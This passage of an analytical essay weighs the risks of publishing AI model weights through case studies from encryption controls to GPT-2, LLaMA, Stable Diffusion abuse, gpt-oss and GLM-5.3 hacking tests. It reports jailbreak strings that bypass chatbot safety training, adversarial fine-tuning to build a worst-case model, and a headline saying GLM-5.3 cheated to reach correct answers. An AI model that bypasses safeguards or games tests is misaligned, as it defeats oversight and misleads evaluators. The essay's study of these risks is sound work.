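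The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in steps. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more lenient controls, and it offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a message encrypted with a 56-bit key in 56 hours, using a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 new rules let companies export most consumer encryption products with keys of any length after a single review. The rules also let anyone publish open source encryption code online after notifying the government.

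### Who was right about encryption?

Opponents of the controls had predicted that foreigners would write their own encryption and American companies would lose sales. The first prediction was right. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. The size of the losses is much less certain. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, estimated them at a few hundred million dollars a year or more. An industry group, which had an incentive to estimate high, had forecast $30 billion to $60 billion by 2000.

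Officials had predicted that strong encryption would keep investigators from reading intercepted messages. American courts began collecting figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, and for over a decade they recorded no case in which this happened. The first cases appeared in the report for 2012. By 2019, investigators were encountering encryption in more than 400 wiretaps a year and could read very few of them. The problem officials predicted did arise, but more than ten years later than they expected.

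The controls may deserve some credit for the quiet years. Companies disliked maintaining two versions of a product, so limits on exports also slowed the spread of strong encryption at home. We don't know how much the NSA learned from messages that would otherwise have been unreadable, because it doesn't publish that. But most of the National Research Council's committee on encryption policy had security clearances and received classified briefings. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without the secret material, and that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them.

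Hardly anyone foresaw that the weak encryption keys required by American export rules in the 1990s would make web connections vulnerable two decades later. American websites had to support this "export-grade" encryption for foreign visitors as well as the strong kind, and many programs still supported it long after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which someone who could intercept a connection changed the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server supplied one, and because of a bug, many browsers accepted it even though they had asked for a strong key. The attacker could then break the weak key with about $100 of rented computing power and read or alter everything on the connection.

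More than a third of secure websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's own. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described a similar attack that worked on 8.4% of the million most popular sites. A rule meant to keep foreigners' messages readable endangered Americans fifteen years after its repeal, though programmers share the blame, since they could have deleted the old code.

This is good evidence that restrictions have unforeseen effects. However, the damage came from making products weaker, not from keeping them private, so the evidence is more relevant to laws that would require back doors in AI systems than to a developer withholding weights. Openness is also easier to justify for encryption than for AI. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and its main drawback is that investigators lose information. An AI model that can break into a bank's computers lets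 its user attack other people directly.

### GPT-2's nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with a page of fairly coherent English. It had 1.5 billion parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as Kimi K3. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse, so it published only the smallest version at first. It called this decision an experiment and released larger versions over the next nine months. Between releases, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by three of the versions.

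| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step, which OpenAI had treated as the most sensitive, made little difference to readers. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that monitoring had found people discussing misuse but no strong evidence of actual misuse. Other researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output.

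Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get attention while making its work impossible to reproduce. They were right that the model was mostly harmless and that withholding it couldn't last. Two graduate students at Brown University trained a copy of the full model with about $50,000 of cloud computing and published it in August, over two months before OpenAI released the original. In the earlier calculation, this makes the chance that someone else would publish an equivalent 100%, so the last months of waiting could achieve very little.

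Defenders answer that OpenAI couldn't have known this in February, and that the delay did little harm and gave researchers time to study detection and misuse. These points are fair, but the monitoring was good at finding amateurs who talk on public forums and bad at finding government propagandists, who don't. We also can't tell whether the staged release prevented misuse or there was hardly any to prevent because the model wrote so unreliably.

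OpenAI was right about the kind of misuse to expect from GPT-2, but that misuse only became practical with better models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, identified 49 sites with mostly AI-written content in spring 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. Some had accidentally published a chatbot's error messages as articles. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported closing the accounts of propagandists in Russia, China and elsewhere who used its services. Much of the misuse came through closed services. GPT-2 is poor evidence that such warnings will always be false alarms, because the misuse came later.

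### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a different compromise in February 2023. It announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to approved researchers under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but had little success.

Within three weeks of the announcement, a programmer had got the smallest version running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had spent less than $600 fine-tuning it to follow instructions. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta with similar worries, and also raised the risk of fraud, malware and harassment.

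Nobody has traced a large increase in any of these to LLaMA. This is weak evidence against the more alarming predictions, because victims of a phishing email can't tell which model wrote it, and because ChatGPT, released three months before the leak, had already given criminals another source of fluent text. The benefits are easier to trace. In July 2023 researchers used a model derived from LLaMA to find strings of text that bypassed chatbots' safety training, and the same strings often worked on ChatGPT and other closed models. The experiment required access to weights. It exposed a flaw in services that millions of people used, but it also showed attackers how to exploit it.

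The leak shows most clearly that licensing weights to a large group of people doesn't reliably keep the weights private. Nobody can say what the leak changed in the long run, because Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to nearly everyone that July.

### When the feared harm appeared

Image generators have a worse record. In August 2022 Stability AI and its partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion. A few months earlier, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2 as a closed service with filters and a waiting list. Stable Diffusion had a filter too, but users could switch it off by changing a line or so of code. Its responsible AI licence forbade exploiting or harming minors, but this had no obvious effect on people who were willing to commit a serious crime.

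People used Stable Diffusion to make images of child sexual abuse. Some trained it further on pictures of real victims to produce new images of them. In June 2023 Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff reported in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM* that realistic AI-generated images were still less than 1% of the material in the abuse communities they examined, but they expected the share to grow. That autumn the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The IWF found that offenders preferred Stable Diffusion because they could run it on their own computers, where no company could detect what they were doing.

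AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse followed. The IWF found 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, about 65% of them in the most severe legal category. These counts cover only what analysts came across, so they don't measure how much exists. The IWF can't always tell which model made a video, but it has reported that offenders fine-tune freely available video models on abuse material.

The problem began before Stable Diffusion's release, in its training data. In December 2023 Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the public dataset behind the model had links to 3,226 suspected child sexual abuse images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0, but many users complained and kept using version 1.5. In August 2024 the company Runway took down the main copy of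 version 1.5 on Hugging Face, but other copies stayed online.

This harm was predictable, because OpenAI had listed sexual images among the risks of DALL-E 2 before Stable Diffusion existed, and had removed many explicit pictures from that model's training data. The case is evidence against the claim that the consequences of a release are too unpredictable to act on. A ban might not have prevented the harm, though, because weaker open image models were already available and another group might have published a good one within months. Training Stable Diffusion on fewer explicit pictures would at least have made the abuse harder, and would have kept more of the benefits of release than a ban.

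Closed services can fail in the same way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. X had released the image feature with inadequate safeguards. It restricted the feature within weeks after a public outcry, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion on offenders' computers.

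### The code-breaking discoveries of 2026

In late 2026 the American government was again trying to control cryptography, this time because it was worried about AI that could break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics involved. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these conversations had been going on since the summer. The companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

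On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of classified networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their research on cryptography. Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a summary of the report (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

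Two days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they were keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't mention a pause.

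Two anonymous sources in a Reuters report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), said that Google had also paused and that the NSA was considering stricter rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would get a first look at important findings. VandeHei, by contrast, thought it unclear whether all the companies had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). It is therefore still uncertain how much the agency asked for and whether the companies were free to refuse.

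The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing the research but not to keeping some results quiet for a while. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But cryptographers trust an encryption method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so a pause in honest attempts leaves everyone less sure which methods are safe. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on them.)

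OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research is done and who sees the results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones can't. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, the delay has used up to two-thirds of that lead.

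Secrecy has also caused problems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that neither the government nor the companies named the affected encryption methods, so outsiders began to guess. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. Another expert inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem was probably in a widely used type called 256-bit elliptic curves, and Schneier heard something similar from a source. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and break important systems. Attackers may also learn from the guesses where to look, even though the companies have kept their methods secret.

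It is too early to know who is right, but the aim is different from in the 1990s. The export controls kept foreign users' encryption weak indefinitely, whereas keeping an attack secret gives people time to install something stronger. (Soghoian wonders whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, in which case it may have had less innocent reasons for keeping quiet.) Option value is a good argument for this kind of temporary delay, but it is unclear how long the delay can last. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. If Chinese developers really are three months behind, they could make the same discoveries before most of the world has switched.

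## How much harm does open release add?

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were several years premature, but people did use Stable Diffusion in roughly the ways OpenAI had feared they would use image generators. To judge which of these a new release will resemble, we need to estimate its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If criminals can get the same help from a search engine or from a model that another company has already published, the release adds little harm, however alarming the model's answers look.

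### One threat in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the estimate of added harm into six steps. For example, the threat might be that criminals will use a newly published model to find an unknown flaw in a web browser and steal its users' files.

1. Define the threat: who would attack whom, and by what means. Here, a small criminal group wants documents it can sell or use for blackmail.
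2. Estimate the risk without the model. Criminals already find browser flaws themselves or buy them from people who do.
3. List the existing defences. Browser makers pay outsiders to report flaws, and most browsers install fixes automatically.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk. It isn't enough that the model can find flaws. The group must do better with it than with its next best tool, which might be an older open model, a closed service or a hired expert.
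5. Ask how easily defenders can deal with the added risk. Browser makers could run the same model on their own code, but they would need time to fix what it found.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The estimate may assume that the group can't afford the hardware, for example, which will stop being true as prices fall.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated flaw-finding but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Their judgment about flaw-finding was reasonable at the time but is now out of date.

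The fourth step is difficult because people have to agree on what to compare the model with, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report warns that they often can't. The first step is easier, but developers tend to rush it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that they leave their assumptions about the attacker vague or unstated. Zhang wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test anything. These assumptions greatly affect what a result means. For example, OpenAI has tested a model on the assumption that the attacker can spend over a million dollars on computing, whereas the largest laboratory trial recruited mostly undergraduates and had them work alone.

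### Do small increments add up?

The 2026 Safety Report also raises the objection that if each model is compared only with the last one, acceptable increases in risk add up. If each of twenty releases raises a risk by 2%, no single release looks alarming, but the total rise is about 49% (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). A government that would tolerate a total rise of 10% would have to stop releases after the fourth.

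Each of the twenty developers can truthfully say that its model added only 2%. So marginal risk is the right measure for one developer deciding whether to publish, but a government writing a rule for all twenty needs a fixed baseline. This could be the risk in a particular year, or a level of ability beyond which a release needs special justification.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Once someone has published a model that exceeds it, blocking another equally capable model protects hardly anyone.

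The calculation also assumes that defences do not improve. If defenders reduce the risk by 2% between releases, the total after twenty releases is slightly lower than at the start, since 1.02 × 0.98 is just under 1. Nobody can measure risks this precisely, so people will disagree about whether defences are offsetting the added risk.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI used both kinds of comparison in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to what it can do after strangers have retrained it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and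 a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then trained the larger gpt-oss model further on biology and hacking, using OpenAI's best methods, and kept the resulting models private.

The fixed standard was the level OpenAI calls "High". A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests, but did worse than o3 on the others and at hacking. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model hadn't reached High in either field.

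Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with the best open-weight models of the time. It was generally the most capable in biology, but not by much. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They acknowledged that they didn't give the rival models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. Equal training would probably have made gpt-oss's marginal risk look even smaller.

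Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI relied on "a moving target", used its own internal framework and had no external oversight. The first complaint is only partly fair, because whether gpt-oss is below High doesn't depend on what DeepSeek has published. The complaint about oversight is stronger, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests and made the decision. It did at least publish its tests. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

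A more basic worry is that no test can prove a model harmless. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Wallace and colleagues are more optimistic, and regard poor performance on simulated computer networks as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for a real attack. This seems right for a given model and set of methods, provided the testers really tried, but the sign becomes less reliable as other people find better ways to use the model.

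Conclusions about what AI in general can do go out of date even faster. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex cyberattacks from start to finish. Eight months later Anthropic announced a closed model that could build sophisticated attacks by itself, and by the autumn of 2026 anyone could download a model with similar capabilities.

### How much do models help novices in biology?

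Most biology tests for AI consist of questions, and people who get good answers may still fail in a laboratory. The best evidence on this comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off, so the models were closer to open-weight ones than to the services the public uses.

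| Outcome | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance, though the people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

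This is good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a moderate one. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of completing the core tasks to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result.

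Even a multiplier of 1.4 could matter if the harm is large enough. Suppose ten people in a decade try to make a pathogen, each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, and a success would kill 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. Multiplying each person's chance by 1.4 adds 400 expected deaths, and the increase would be larger if AI also encouraged more people to try. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones.

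Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (It describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.) On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. But on a virology test with long answers, people with AI did no better than people without it.

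The two studies support Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a lack of practical skill is a serious obstacle even for someone with good advice, but they don't show how large the obstacle is now. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the best open-weight models of December 2026 are almost certainly more capable than the closed models its participants used. Results from undergraduates working alone for four hours at a time may also be a poor guide to what a determined group with one trained member could do.

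Both studies compare AI with no AI, but someone deciding on a release needs to compare a world with the new open model to one with only closed services and older open models. The first open model of a given ability would account for the whole effect if closed services stopped every dangerous request, and for much less if they let many through.

### GLM-5.3 and hacking

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, so computer tests are much closer to the real activity. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen quote a Beijing analyst who believed no Chinese AI company had publicly given safety as a reason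 for such a delay before. The warning was also good advertising, as critics had said of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, so it needed checking.

A month after the release, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Vonk (2026) reports the main numbers in *Open weights, no brakes*. On a test of building complete attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that involved taking full control of other open source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3,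 never succeeded.

The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be chance. The difference between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 on the second test may also be chance. If the two GLM models were equally good and each tried each task once, all four successes would go to the newer model about 6% of the time. Anthropic's interpretation that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold needs support from other evidence.

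One of Anthropic's researchers set GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to make a page that could steal files from Firefox users. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

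Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes the argument as one between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. Nvidia also has an interest, since it sells chips to people who run open models. But Z.ai, which benefits if its model is judged safe to publish, gave an account of the model's abilities similar to Anthropic's. Twelve days before Anthropic published, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. There is therefore no serious doubt about the model's ability, and the dispute is about how much harm will follow.

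Fasano and colleagues say the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, although they accept that it also helps defenders. Their comparison with Mythos Preview doesn't establish that increase, because most criminals had no access to it. They could already use older open models and the closed services anyone could pay for. GLM-5.3 was clearly better than the older open models, but it was less of an advance on the closed services, since Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models from December 2025 onwards.

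So the release mainly added the chance to use such skills unsupervised. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards as weak, but stronger ones would have given only limited protection, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and nobody can monitor how they use it.

Price also affects marginal risk. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a less capable open model. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, so a cheap model can be dangerous even if it usually fails.

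### From simulations to attacks

AISI's main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model until step 11 and then stalled. The network had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company should be harder to attack. However, real attackers would try to get the best out of the models, and AISI made no special effort to do so.

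Memorization can also make a model look better at finding flaws than it is. Irregular planted flaws in open source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can detect what was changed, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. This weakens the evidence from planted flaws but not from the browser experiments, where the flaws were new.

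Nathan Lambert points out that even with a working attack on a browser, somebody still has to set up the malicious page and get people to visit it before anything can be stolen. In early October, over a month after the release, he wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it.

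Later that month, there was a rush of reports of critical flaws in popular software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert mostly stood by his view but wrote that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a long and expensive effort to repair the world's software.

These events are better evidence about AI in general than about open weights. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), researchers used OpenAI's and Google's models to find the PHP flaws, and reported the flaws so they could be fixed. As of 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK.

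We should also expect to hear less about misuse of open models than of closed ones. OpenAI could report on propagandists because it could see their accounts, but nobody has such records for GLM-5.3. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects attackers to use open models to secretly look for unknown flaws and to run long frauds with little human supervision. Both are easy to miss, and the search for flaws might not be noticed until long after the flaws were found.

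The lack of reported disasters is still evidence. Suppose we started with a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 would cause a large wave of attacks within two months, and a 40% chance that the public would notice such a wave. After two months without reports, the chance that a wave has happened falls to about 38%. If the chance of noticing were 90%, it would fall to about 9%. Attacks that shut down hospitals or power stations are hard to hide, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence against those, but much weaker evidence against espionage and theft.

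### Which findings would justify holding back a model?

For biological weapons, the most convincing finding would come from repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with the model in question and giving the comparison group the internet and the best open-weight model already available. If 25% of people with the new model completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others, that would be about 19 people against 5 in groups the size of the original trial's. Such a difference would be very unlikely to be chance, and it would be a strong reason to withhold that model.

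But the original trial took eight weeks, and the results came out six months after it ended. A developer that wants to publish in a fortnight won't wait for a trial like that. A version of OpenAI's test is a reasonable substitute if the testers retrain the rival open models in the same way. If the new model then reaches the High level and no other open model does, the developer should withhold it at least until a laboratory trial has shown whether novices can use the ability.

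For hacking, the key finding would be that a model repeatedly produces working attacks on up-to-date, widely used software, and does so far more often than any existing open model. GLM-5.3 came close to this standard. The browser experiments would have justified delaying the weights for longer than two weeks, so that the makers of important software could first look for the same flaws. They don't justify keeping the weights private forever, because the reason for delay weakens as people fix the flaws. Now that the weights are public, a new model that only matches GLM-5.3 adds little harm by itself.

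High scores on written biology tests shouldn't be enough to justify restricting release, given how little the laboratory trial found. A single dangerous answer shouldn't be enough either if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

The hardest case is when tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a state with moderate resources to develop weapons of mass destruction. It sold access to the model anyway. Forbidding open release whenever such doubt exists would soon block every leading model, including many harmless ones. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw it or tighten its safeguards if it proves dangerous, as Anthropic could with Opus 4.6.

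## Does open release help defenders and spread power?

Besides arguing that the added harm is small, supporters of open weights say that publishing a model prevents harm, because defenders get the same tools as attackers, and that it stops a few companies and governments from controlling AI. The technology industry argued about both claims in public in July 2026.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

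That month, some American officials reportedly wanted to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little later, OpenAI.

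Anthropic didn't sign. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He and the signers agree on several points:

- Governments shouldn't ban open-weight models as a category.
- Open weights let more organisations build on AI and give customers more control. They also strengthen competition, though Amodei says only "at least for some use cases".
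- Developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.
- Governments should deal with improper distillation through targeted legal and commercial rules. (Distillation means training one model on another's outputs.)

The letter and Amodei agree on little about distillation. The letter defends distillation as a common technique and objects only to unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones.

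Amodei disputes two claims that he attributes to the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to AI's capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

The letter's claims are more cautious than this suggests. Its signers write that open models "broaden defensive capability" and that AI safety "may depend on" letting more people test and strengthen models. Someone could accept both statements and still think attackers gain more. Amodei doesn't claim to know the answer either, and wants mandatory tests before release to settle it. The signers also favour testing, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". So the two sides would probably disagree about a model that did badly on a test but hadn't yet hurt anyone.

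As in the argument over GLM-5.3, both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say greater scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. The letter's signers include the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD and many companies that rent out computers for running open models.

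These interests are a good reason to check each side's facts, but they aren't evidence of whether defenders gain more than attackers. They also don't always match people's positions. OpenAI and Google sell closed models but signed anyway, and Amodei opposes banning Chinese models and says a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

### Patches and vaccines

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of international relations use the term for weapons such as machine guns. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) extended it to knowledge and asked when publishing a dangerous discovery helps attackers more than defenders. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security.

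How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The same factors apply to defenders, but the benefit to them also depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

The case for disclosing software flaws is strong by these standards. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. It therefore makes sense to give the software's maker time to prepare a patch and then publish the flaw, as is usual in computer security.

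In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security took a similar approach to locks. He published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is an even worse case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps people make bombs but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

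Amodei gives the example of biology, where he worries that capable models could let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid vaccines. Scientists designed one of those vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. But it took most of a year to test the first vaccines and get them authorised, and much longer to make billions of doses and persuade people to take them.

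An AI model would presumably help most with vaccine design, which was already the fast part. And for some viruses, such as HIV, even a long effort has not produced a vaccine.

Amodei's comparison may exaggerate the attacker's advantage. Making a virus also takes slow laboratory work, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial mostly failed at it even with AI. Defenders have measures that don't depend on the particular virus, such as masks and the screening of DNA orders. Still, an attacker needs to succeed only once, in one laboratory, whereas a vaccine has to reach most of the world.

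Shevlane and Dafoe were more concerned about attacks that exploit social habits, as when criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. No software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and most people wouldn't want to lose that trust. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They didn't consider the other benefits of openness, so this isn't a complete case for secrecy.

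Publishing a model also differs from publishing a flaw. Someone who finds a flaw can warn the maker of the affected program first. A model that is good at hacking gives everyone a way to find flaws in many programs, and its developer can't warn every maker because it doesn't know which flaws people will find. Defenders then have to find and fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

### More flaws than people can fix

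Defenders have become faster at searching for software flaws. Emberson (2026) reported in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

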